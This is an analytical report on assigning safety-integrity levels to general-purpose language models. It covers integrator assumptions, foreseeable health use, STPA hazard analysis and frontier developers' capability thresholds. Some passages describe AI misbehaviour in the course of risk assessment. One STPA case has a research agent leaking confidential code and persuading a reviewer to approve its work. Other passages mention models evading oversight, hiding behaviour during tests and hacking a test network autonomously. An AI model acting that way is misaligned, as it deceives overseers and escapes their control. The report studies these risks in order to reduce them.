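| Users | Someone able to spot a wrong dose reads each answer before anyone acts on it | Partly: software can demand a click but not attention |
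| Vector (interface) | Answers appear on a screen and do not operate equipment | Yes, by inspecting the connections |
| Vector (model) | The hospital uses the tested version with unchanged instructions and settings | Yes if it runs the release itself; otherwise only with the developer's help |
| Vector (data) | Staff ask questions like those in the developer's tests | Partly, by comparing questions from a trial with the test set |
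| Protected characteristics | Answers about children, pregnant patients and disabled patients are as accurate as the rest | Partly: rare combinations will escape testing |
| Assets | Staff can reach the procedures by a route that does not depend on the same model | Partly: a supplier may not disclose which model a backup uses |

The assumption about a human reader needs careful wording. Khlaaf lists nine roles that a person "in the loop" may fill, including correcting errors, bearing responsibility and adding friction to a process. A nurse who is there only to bear responsibility would satisfy a loosely worded assumption without making patients safer.

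The assumptions about accuracy require the integrator to recognise a wrong answer. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) points out that general-purpose AI has no settled standard of correctness for open-ended outputs, whereas developers of narrow AI could calculate accuracy for a task fixed in advance. Limiting the product to quoting doses restores a standard of correctness, because a checker only has to compare two numbers.

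Even so, the testing grows quickly. If a hospital tries *n* independent, representative questions and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p* once

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The hospital needs 29 questions to show an error rate below one in ten, the upper edge of the SIL 1 band for functions needed less than once a year. It needs 299 to show a rate below one in 100, and 2,995 for one in 1,000. If only 1% of questions concern pregnant patients, a random sample would have to contain about 29,900 questions to include 299 about them. The hospital could collect such questions deliberately, but only for groups it has thought of. Habli and colleagues warn that legal lists of protected characteristics are often too coarse to reveal unfair treatment of people who belong to several groups at once. Passing these tests would not be enough on its own to assign the model a SIL.

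The assumption about a backup can fail even when the hospital buys a different model. McDermid and colleagues expect two models trained on the same data to have similar limitations, so both might misread the same badly formatted dosage table.

### Does variation in use defeat the method?

McDermid and colleagues object that the supplier of an element out of context has to analyse every way it might be used. Their example is a flat electric motor that suddenly brakes. On a single front wheel, this fault pulls the car to one side, but on the rear axle it slows both rear wheels and may spin the car on ice. The supplier therefore has to rate the severity and the driver's chance of keeping control again for each layout.

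The problem is larger for a language model. Even if each of the eight assumptions above could turn out in only two ways, there would be 2⁸ = 256 settings to analyse for one product in one hospital.

The same three researchers helped write *The BIG Argument*, which offers a way around the difficulty. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Habli and colleagues divide a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, into linked modules. One module covers the general-purpose model, its capabilities and its safeguards. Another covers a model adapted to a specific purpose, and can draw on the first module if the adapted model builds on a general-purpose one. A third covers the whole system in its setting, including its hazards and the people who oversee it. An ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk sits above these modules.

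With this division, the developer doesn't have to foresee every use. They write the general-purpose module once, and each integrator supplies a system module for their intended use. Habli and colleagues recommend assessing safety risk as soon as the context is known. Before that, developers should make sure a model lacks behaviours that would be worrying in any context, such as hiding what it does during tests.

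In one of their examples, researchers had trained a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can seriously harm a patient. The model recommended such changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers added a penalty for sudden changes and retrained the model, which reduced the figure to 8%. They could not have derived that penalty from the model without its clinical context, because the penalty depends on what the drug does to a patient.

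Those researchers could retrain their model, but a hospital that rents access to a commercial one usually can't do so as freely. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) extend the BIG argument to integrators of closed-source systems in safety-critical settings. They acknowledge that how developers build these models can be too complex for established assurance methods, which were designed for a specific context. These integrators depend on the developer for evidence they can't produce themselves.

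The modular approach answers the objection, but only for an integrator with a definite use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, so a module about the model alone can only be part of a safety case.

That module is also the least developed. Habli and colleagues say that arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage and have not yet had independent scrutiny. Most work so far concerns large-scale dangers such as help with weapons, whereas the hospital needs to know how often the release misquotes a dose. Until developers publish that kind of evidence, integrators will have to produce much of it in their own trials.

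### Accept, add protection or refuse

Three hypothetical buyers are considering the release. One, a hospital, wants to use it exactly as the developer assumed. Its own hazard analysis gives SIL 1, and its engineers confirm all eight assumptions, with the developer's help where needed. The hospital can accept the release if the developer has good evidence for the level. Šljivo and colleagues require engineers to reassess all of a component's contracts whenever they modify the component or the system design, so the hospital will need to repeat the checks after any such change, including a new version of the model.

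Suppose another hospital wants to send the doses straight to its infusion pumps, and its hazard analysis now gives SIL 2. This use breaks the assumptions about the screen and the human reader. The hospital's engineers could add a conventional program that blocks any dose outside the pharmacy's limits. Habli and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a drone, in which a monitor stops an AI component from sending sudden large changes of direction to the propellers. They note that this may reduce what engineers have to prove about the AI itself. But a dose can be within the limits and still be wrong for the patient, so the pump would also have to show each setting to a nurse and wait for confirmation. This restores the human reader that the developer assumed. The two measures close the gap if the engineers can show that together they provide the missing protection.

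A third buyer wants to let patients at home ask the release anything about their medicines. There are no hospital procedures to cite, no trained readers and no limit on who asks. Adding enough protection would amount to building a different product, so the buyer should not use the release this way, whatever the legal force of the developer's stated conditions. The buyer could still ask the developer to assume home use and collect evidence for it, but the developer would have to start again with a new safety goal and perhaps a higher integrity level.

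## Finding the worst reasonably foreseeable use

People at home already ask general chatbots about their medicines, whether or not the developer has listed that as an assumed use. A developer who grades a model only for the uses they chose will overlook harm from other uses. They could instead look for the most harmful reasonably foreseeable use and set the integrity level for that use.

### Intended use, foreseeable misuse and abuse

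Much of the vocabulary in safety standards comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51. It defines intended use as use that follows the information supplied with a product or, if there is none, "generally understood patterns of usage". Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour", including the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

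ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, has almost the same definition of misuse. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, explains that such misuse can be deliberate or accidental. One of its examples is a patient who shares a blood-sampling lancet with relatives, although the instructions limit it to a single use. By contrast, a manufacturer could not reasonably foresee a surgeon using a disposable general-purpose scalpel for experimental microsurgery on nerves.

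The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the EU AI Act's versions of these terms. The "intended purpose" is the use the provider intends, as specified in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Foreseeable misuse is use that departs from that purpose but that one could reasonably expect, either because of how people behave or because the system interacts with another one, which may itself be AI. An example might be a purchasing program that orders medicine based on a chatbot's answer.

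Unlike Guide 51's definition, the Act's doesn't fall back on patterns of usage when the supplier provides no information. Both of the Act's definitions also refer to AI systems, not models, so an analyst applying them to a model has to imagine at least a simple product around it, such as a chat window.

The Act defines foreseeable misuse as falling outside the intended purpose. According to a note in Guide 51, people working on consumer safety increasingly use "reasonably foreseeable use" to cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse. In this wider sense, the worst reasonably foreseeable use may be one that the supplier advertises or forbids.

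CEN and CENELEC's *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), guidance from two European standards bodies, classes as abuse both uses that the manufacturer could not anticipate and uses that the user knows to be unlawful. It lets manufacturers ignore abuse except in certain areas, such as security. An analyst who followed this guidance literally could exclude every criminal use of a language model, even though some criminals will predictably ask one for help. By contrast, ISO 14971 covers even deliberate violations if they are foreseeable, according to the Johner Institute, and the hazard analysis in IEC 61508 includes malicious action. The security exception seems a better precedent for a language model than the general rule, because developers already build safeguards against people who mean harm.

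### From a list of uses to one worst case

Guide 51 recommends identifying the users of a product, then its uses, then the hazards, and only then estimating the risk. An analyst could adapt this order to a general-purpose model in five steps:

1. List the model's uses from usage records, the supplier's advertising, products that others have built on the model, and incident reports.
2. Find the hazards in each use.
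3. Discard any hazard to which the model cannot contribute.
4. Rate the remaining hazards by the severity of the harm.
5. Starting with the most severe, keep the first one whose use passes a written test of foreseeability.

Usage records need to be detailed to be of much help. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI figures that put practical advice at 28.1% of requests, writing at 21% and coding help at 4.6%. Practical advice could include both a request for a recipe and a question about chest pain. The fall in writing's share also shows that a list of uses can be out of date within two years.

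Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* sorts conversations more finely, assigning each to one of 28 main subjects. It covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American volunteers shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the largest subject, at 10.2%, or 22% in a broader count that included emotional support.

Incident reports can reveal uses that suppliers would not advertise. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI faced seven lawsuits in California in 2025 alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides and psychological harm. An allegation is enough to put a use on the list of reasonably foreseeable uses, even though it doesn't establish what caused a death.

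### Health questions as a test case

In January 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health every day. Over 5% of all messages were about health care, according to the report, which Axios covered in *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). About 200 million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked a health question each week, according to Gizmodo's *More Than 40 Million People Use ChatGPT Daily for Healthcare Advice*.

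Estimates for American adults vary more. A poll published in March 2026 by KFF, a health research organisation, found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. An OpenAI survey, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*, found that three in five had used AI tools for their health in the past three months. The surveys may have counted different things, but even the lower figure is high enough to make this use clearly foreseeable.

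What people ask matters more for the hazard analysis. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults. 25% used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, 20% to understand laboratory results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The last use is probably the most dangerous, because a wrong answer could lead someone having a heart attack to stay home.

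Many of these users have nobody to catch a mistake. About 42% of those who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional, according to a KFF poll cited in Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, though some of their questions presumably didn't need one. The Rutgers University researchers found that the share of conversations about health peaked at about one in eight around 5 and 6 in the morning, when most clinics are closed.

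A supplier can try to exclude such uses in its terms. Fortune reported that OpenAI changed its usage policies in November 2025 to "walk back" ChatGPT's ability to give medical advice. A spokesperson said that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would continue to help people understand health information. The 2026 surveys show that people kept asking it about symptoms and treatments.

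Terms like these can turn an intended use into a misuse, but they don't make it less foreseeable. ISO/IEC also rank information for users last among ways to reduce risk, after safer design and protective devices, because people may not follow it.

A prohibition can change who has the legal duties. CEE Legal Matters describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to screen job applications with its Copilot assistant, but a customer's employee does it anyway. Under the AI Act, the employer might then become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. The applicants would face the same risk of an unfair rejection whoever was responsible.

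### Finding hazards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Once analysts have a list of uses, they need a way to find the hazards in each. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for ways that people, organisations and machines could fail to keep a process within safe limits, even when every part works as designed. The method has four stages, illustrated below with an invented example in which someone asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor.

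The analyst begins by naming the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For example, one loss is that a person dies because treatment came too late. The corresponding hazard is that a person with an urgent illness believes treatment can wait.

They then draw a diagram of who directs what, and what information comes back. The developer sets the model's instructions, the model advises the user, and the user decides whether to call a doctor. In the other direction, the user describes their symptoms to the model. The diagram already shows a gap in feedback, because the developer may see samples of conversations but will rarely learn what happened to the user.

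The third stage is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. STPA lists four ways: the action is missing, taking it causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. For example, a model could fail to advise a user to seek urgent care, send the user to a clinic that cannot treat the illness, give the advice only after a dozen questions about medical history, or drop it as soon as the user objects.

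Finally, the analyst works out why each of these might happen. The user may leave out a symptom because they don't know it matters, or the model may answer a question about a baby as if it were about an adult. The developer's tests may contain only complete, well-written descriptions, which would reveal neither problem.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and has access to confidential code. The loss to prevent was a leak of that code. The analysis found technical causes, such as a faulty reset that nobody verifies, and human ones, such as the agent persuading a reviewer to approve its work. It also found organisational causes. For example, security staff may lack the authority to stop the agent when research managers want to keep it running.

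Mylius notes that leading developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. However, the study doesn't show that STPA would beat a good workshop, because Mylius compared STPA only with a published sketch of a safety case for the same scenario, which wasn't meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

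The effort need not be prohibitive. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

STPA doesn't supply the list of uses. Mylius started with one known scenario and took its 18 hazards from an assumed threat model. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) also chose the uses before applying the method. Their three cases were a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin dosing system and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the main steps work for AI but need adapting to problems such as opaque models and complex outputs.

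The image generators come closest to a general-purpose model, but Rismani and colleagues still chose only one use to study. They gathered information on it through eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Few developers could repeat that for every use on a long list, so it makes sense to start with the uses that look most dangerous.

The next step is to remove hazards that the model cannot contribute to. For example, a release that accepts only text can't misread a photograph of a rash, so that hazard can be removed. If the model merely refused a request in testing, that is a weaker reason to remove a hazard, because users may find a way around the refusal.

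### Three tests of foreseeability

The fifth step requires a rule for deciding which uses count as foreseeable. Three candidates follow from the definitions: a use counts if people have already used the model that way, if the supplier has promoted it, or if it results from readily predictable behaviour. The table gives illustrative verdicts under each rule for four health-related uses.

| Use | Already observed | Promoted by the supplier | Readily predictable |
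|---|---|---|---|
| Asking what a laboratory result means | Passes | Probably passes | Passes |
| Asking whether chest pain can wait until morning | Passes, if deciding whether to see a doctor is close enough | Arguable | Passes |
| Working out a child's dose at night without checking it | Not established by the surveys above | Fails | Passes |
| Seeking help to poison someone | Depends on incident records | Fails | Passes, unless the analyst excludes abuse |

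For observed use, CEN and CENELEC recommend considering past use of the same or a similar product, along with accident data and common human behaviour. An analyst can therefore use the record of a new model's predecessors. How often a use must have occurred is less clear. The Johner Institute would count a misuse as foreseeable after a single occurrence, which is manageable for a blood glucose meter. But if a chatbot has 800 million regular users, a use that occurs to only one in a million still involves 800 people. Almost any use would count as foreseeable, so an analyst needs to set a minimum frequency. That choice is a judgement about risk, and a very harmful use might deserve a lower minimum than a mildly harmful one.

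A supplier's promotion of its model is easier to check. According to The Decoder, OpenAI marketed GPT-5 as particularly capable for uses such as checking symptoms. That makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that it couldn't foresee questions about chest pain, even if it also tells people not to treat ChatGPT as a doctor. But if promotion were the only test, a supplier could lower its model's integrity level by advertising less.

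Predictable behaviour is the broadest of the three. It would include the parent working out a dose even if no survey had asked about it. It also depends heavily on the analyst's imagination, and the Johner Institute warns against both treating everything conceivable as foreseeable and dismissing something as unforeseeable because nobody thought of it. One safeguard is to require a written reason, such as who would use the model this way, why, and what they would otherwise do.

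The choice of foreseeability test makes little difference to the most severe harm in ordinary health use, because a question about chest pain passes at least two of the tests and can end in a death. The choice matters far more for criminal use, since a poisoner's request may pass or fail depending on the minimum frequency the test requires and whether it counts abuse.

### When every model gets the top level

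The procedure has a serious flaw. It keeps the most severe hazard, so adding a use to the list can raise the result but never lower it, and the list for a general-purpose model is very long.

On the car industry's scale, any use that can lead to a death has a severity rating of S3. If the developer doesn't know the setting and cautiously assumes the worst exposure (E4) and controllability (C3), the ratings add up to 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D, the highest level. Even a weak, outdated chatbot would get this level, since it can tell someone with chest pain to wait. In aviation, one such death would more likely count as hazardous than catastrophic, giving level B. But a highly capable model might also help someone plan an attack that kills many people, which would raise the level to A. Developers examine this possibility with tests of biological and cyber capability.

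If every model gets the top integrity level, integrators can't use the level to choose between models, and developers can't use it to find where extra work would prevent the most harm. This is true even if capable models are dangerous enough to deserve that level. At least three fixes are possible, none of them from an existing standard.

An analyst could set a separate level for each category of harm, such as wrong health advice, faulty code and help with crime, just as IEC 61508 gives each safety function its own safety integrity level. The developer could then test health answers more rigorously than film recommendations. All the categories share the model's weights, so the weights would need the strictest level of any category, but the filters and tests around them could differ. Analysts could also lower some levels by defining categories narrowly, for instance by separating laboratory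 results from urgent symptoms.

The same weights could run in a public chatbot, in a hospital's tool for looking up procedures and in an agent that can operate a computer. Each configuration has its own foreseeable uses, so each could have its own integrity level. This works well for the hospital's tool if access controls and filters actually restrict it. It makes little difference for the public chatbot, which accepts almost any question and so still gets the highest level. It fails for weights that anyone can download, because the developer can foresee that people will remove the restrictions.

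A causal contribution rule would count a use only if the model made the harm materially more likely or more severe than it would have been without the model. The AI Act contains a related idea in its definition of systemic risk, which, as published by the European Commission, covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The rule suits deliberate misuse, where an assessor can ask how much the model adds to what a criminal could find in a library.

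For health advice, the worst reasonably foreseeable use depends on what the person would have done without the model. False reassurance does more damage to someone who would otherwise have called a doctor than to someone who would have done nothing. KFF found that 80% of American adults had sought health advice from doctors in the past year and 68% from search engines. One in five of those who used AI for health said they did so partly because they had trouble getting or affording care. KFF also notes that search results may include AI-generated summaries, so someone who used a search engine instead might still be relying on a language model.

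Engineers don't normally excuse a dangerous failure because the alternatives are just as bad. A carmaker must still deal with faulty brakes even if a rival's brakes fail just as often. It therefore seems best to apply the causal rule only to deliberate misuse, and otherwise to set an integrity level for each harm category within a stated configuration.

Even this combination won't distinguish between models if severity is the only rating. A recipe assistant that answers only cooking questions could kill someone with an allergy by overlooking nuts in a sauce, so it rates S3, the same as the public chatbot. The two differ in how often a dangerous situation arises and whether anyone can still prevent the harm.

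Suppose, with invented figures, that questions about urgent symptoms make up 2% of the public chatbot's conversations and that fewer than 90% of users would notice a wrong answer in time. On the car scale, this gives S3, E3 and C3, a total of 9, or ASIL C. Suppose also that allergies matter in 0.5% of the recipe assistant's conversations and that 95% of the people affected would check the label. This gives S3, E2 and C2, a total of 7, or ASIL A. Exposure on the car scale doesn't depend on the number of copies in use, so the chatbot would get ASIL C whether it had a thousand users or 800 million.

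## Using dangerous capabilities in place of a known use

The upstream tests described earlier already let developers grade a model using only the model and a set of tests, without guessing what customers will build. The tests cover a few areas where the harm could be catastrophic, such as biological weapons. Developers write down their capability thresholds beforehand, which are the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares policies of this kind from twelve companies.

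### Three developers' thresholds

The table summarises the current versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI calls its two thresholds High and Critical. Google has "tracked" levels for significant risks and "critical" levels for severe ones.

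| Developer | Domain | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Filters, vetted access, continual testing for jailbreaks, security controls |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons | The model can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use |
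| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on a model that has sensitive access and could plausibly commit sabotage | Published reports on the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Anthropic | Automated research | The model could replace all the company's researchers, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, outside review |
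| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts make dangerous new ones, or does the work unaided | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: attacks hardened targets by itself | As above |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | High: equals a strong engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research | As above |
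| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Tracked: significant harm. Critical: severe harm | Both: review of the remaining risk before release. Critical: also a safety case and security level 2+ |
| Google | Cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Critical: the model's help adds to expected harm on a severe scale | As for a critical level above |
| Google | AI research and misalignment | Tracked: can evade basic oversight. Critical: speeds up AI research substantially, or automates it | Tracked: periodic risk reviews. Critical: a safety case and security level 3 or 4 |

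Google's security levels describe how well a company protects a model's weights from theft or tampering, and follow a scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 2+ adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

The three lists of domains differ, so the same model could cross a threshold at one company and none at another. Anthropic has no cyber threshold in this policy, although it tests its models' cyber abilities and filters what customers can do with them. Only Google has a manipulation threshold, which it calls exploratory.

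Several thresholds measure the model's help against a fixed baseline. Google compares it with a world without generative AI, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with the best models of 2023. These comparisons work like the causal contribution rule suggested earlier for deliberate misuse. Because the baseline is fixed, a model doesn't get a lower rating when rivals catch up. But Google may consider rivals later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that one more release probably adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have weaker safeguards, so careless competitors could lower the safeguards Google requires of itself.

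Anthropic's earlier policies came closest to integrity levels. They defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required controls. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate controls in place before reaching the next level. The company has gradually moved away from this approach. In October 2024 it stopped applying the term "ASL" to models and used it only for sets of safeguards, much as the third edition of IEC 61508 separates the level a function requires from the capability a part achieves. In March 2025 it added that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

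In February 2026, Anthropic stopped listing the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but it does not commit to meeting this standard itself if competitors don't. An aircraft supplier working to level A knows which tests to run, whereas Anthropic acknowledges that developers following its approach may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment.

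### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a status it presumes above a certain amount of training computation. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter turns capability thresholds into a procedure:

1. **Identification.** The developer lists risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and works out which are systemic. Four are always included: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.
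2. **Scenarios.** For each systemic risk, the developer describes how the model could lead to the harm.
3. **Analysis.** The developer tests the model, gathers other evidence, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm is.
4. **Acceptance.** The developer defines measurable tiers of risk for each of the four required risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then decides, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable.

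The tiers must refer to capabilities but may also include the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. Since developers must estimate both probability and severity, the procedure resembles IEC 61508 more closely than the companies' own policies do. However, the Code sets no figure for tolerable risk, so each developer proposes its own tiers and must justify them.

The Code has already widened the range of risks that companies document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets European and Californian law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The new document has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework.

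### A "Critical" rating for hacking ability

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this threshold. It has since rated both that model and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical.

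The AI Security Institute, a British government body, provided an outside check in December. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how staff built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had its security design reviewed, and planted no way in. They then tested whether a model could find and use a way in by itself.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model's median cost was $168.

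If the 12 runs were independent, an analyst can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

This is strong evidence about one network. It is relevant mainly to OpenAI's second condition, because the first refers to many real systems. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, provides some evidence for the first condition. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

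The institute's test was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Switching off the safeguards was right for the rating, because the threshold concerns what the model can do before anyone restricts it.

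*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) concludes that the result supports the Critical rating for both models. That seems fair under the second condition, though a network that nobody defends is a weaker example of a hardened target than most large companies would be.

OpenAI must therefore have safeguards both while it develops such models and when it releases them. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse forbidden requests more reliably, and the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky.

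### Two biology judgements

Anthropic calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its higher threshold for novel weapons CB-2. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached CB-1. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, fell short of CB-2.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. However, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations.

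The estimated labour saved thus rose by almost 80%, but not enough to move the model past CB-2. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since each SIL also covers a tenfold range of failure rates. But an engineer who assigns a SIL knows where the range ends. Mowshowitz, a commentator who agrees with Anthropic's judgement, complains that the company hasn't made clear what figure would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that the tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic itself expressed "some uncertainty" when it reached the same conclusion about the preceding model.

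Even when a threshold includes a number, a model's rating can depend as much on the threshold's wording as on the measurement. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether AI has doubled the rate of AI progress. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, and argues that the company should have treated the threshold as crossed. But Anthropic's definition refers to progress in what models can do, which needn't double when research productivity does. Anthropic also clarified in July 2026 that it would not count a case where AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

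The biology rating applies to the underlying model, which Anthropic sells in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic therefore chooses the safeguards based on who the customers are, which is one part of the operational context, but it didn't need this information to rate the model.

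### What a capability test supplies to a risk analysis

For deliberate misuse, a capability test can put an upper limit on severity. If a model can't usefully help anyone build a weapon, it won't add to the deaths that weapons cause. OpenAI's framework also sets a minimum severity of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The limit depends on the accuracy of the test, and an attacker may get more out of the model than the testers did. Google tries to prevent this by giving models extra software and computing power during tests. METR found that only seven of the twelve companies' policies addressed how to draw out a model's full abilities.

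A capability test doesn't measure exposure or the chance to avoid harm. OpenAI's Critical rating doesn't indicate how many people will attempt an attack or how many companies will notice in time. Companies can get better at noticing attacks without any change to the model. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

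On the car industry's scale, a severity of S3 gave ASIL D earlier, when the developer assumed the worst exposure and controllability. With the lowest non-zero ratings for both, the sum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which requires no ASIL. An S3 severity alone could therefore lead to any level, from no ASIL to ASIL D.

Google considers exposure once a model has reached a threshold. Its reviewers may take into account how often people have tried similar misuse and how widely the model will be deployed, since a small, private deployment can pose much less risk than a large public one. But the framework gives no numbers for either factor, so two reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same facts.

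### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

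Companies scored lowest on the inputs that an integrity level depends on. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on finding risks they didn't already know about. Even combining the companies' best practices would give a score of only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk are still being developed.

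These percentages measure how far companies have put certain commitments in writing, not how safe their models are. The criteria build on a framework that one of the co-authors, Siméon Campos, proposed earlier, so a different panel might have weighted them differently. The scores predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's policies, but the finding on tolerable risk still applies to much of the current text. Google, for instance, requires "an acceptable level" of remaining risk without giving a probability.

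### Ordinary errors have no threshold

McDermid and colleagues' objection that a capability is not a hazard applies to these frameworks, but less strongly than it first appears. Google begins with foreseeable paths to severe harm and works back to the smallest set of abilities a model would need for them. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI goes further and comes close to describing a hazard, because it also depends on how much people rely on the model and what it can access. But the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks are the same whether the model is used in a school or a power company.

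The more serious gap concerns everyday mistakes. Misreading a drug chart or miscalculating the load on a beam crosses none of the thresholds in the table, no matter who relies on the answer. Capability can even be a misleading guide to the risk of such mistakes, because a weaker model will usually make more of them but is less likely to reach a threshold and trigger stronger safeguards. Google treats a model that reaches no threshold as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. That judgement covers only the severe and significant risks in its framework, so it does not show that a hospital can safely use the model for advice on doses.

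The developers have reasons for keeping the scope narrow. The Decoder reports that OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. A wrong dose is plausible and measurable, but it isn't a new kind of harm, and one patient's death falls far below OpenAI's definition of severe. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on catastrophic risks, and it handles other concerns through its usage rules and its research on social effects. Google also uses other internal practices for other risks.

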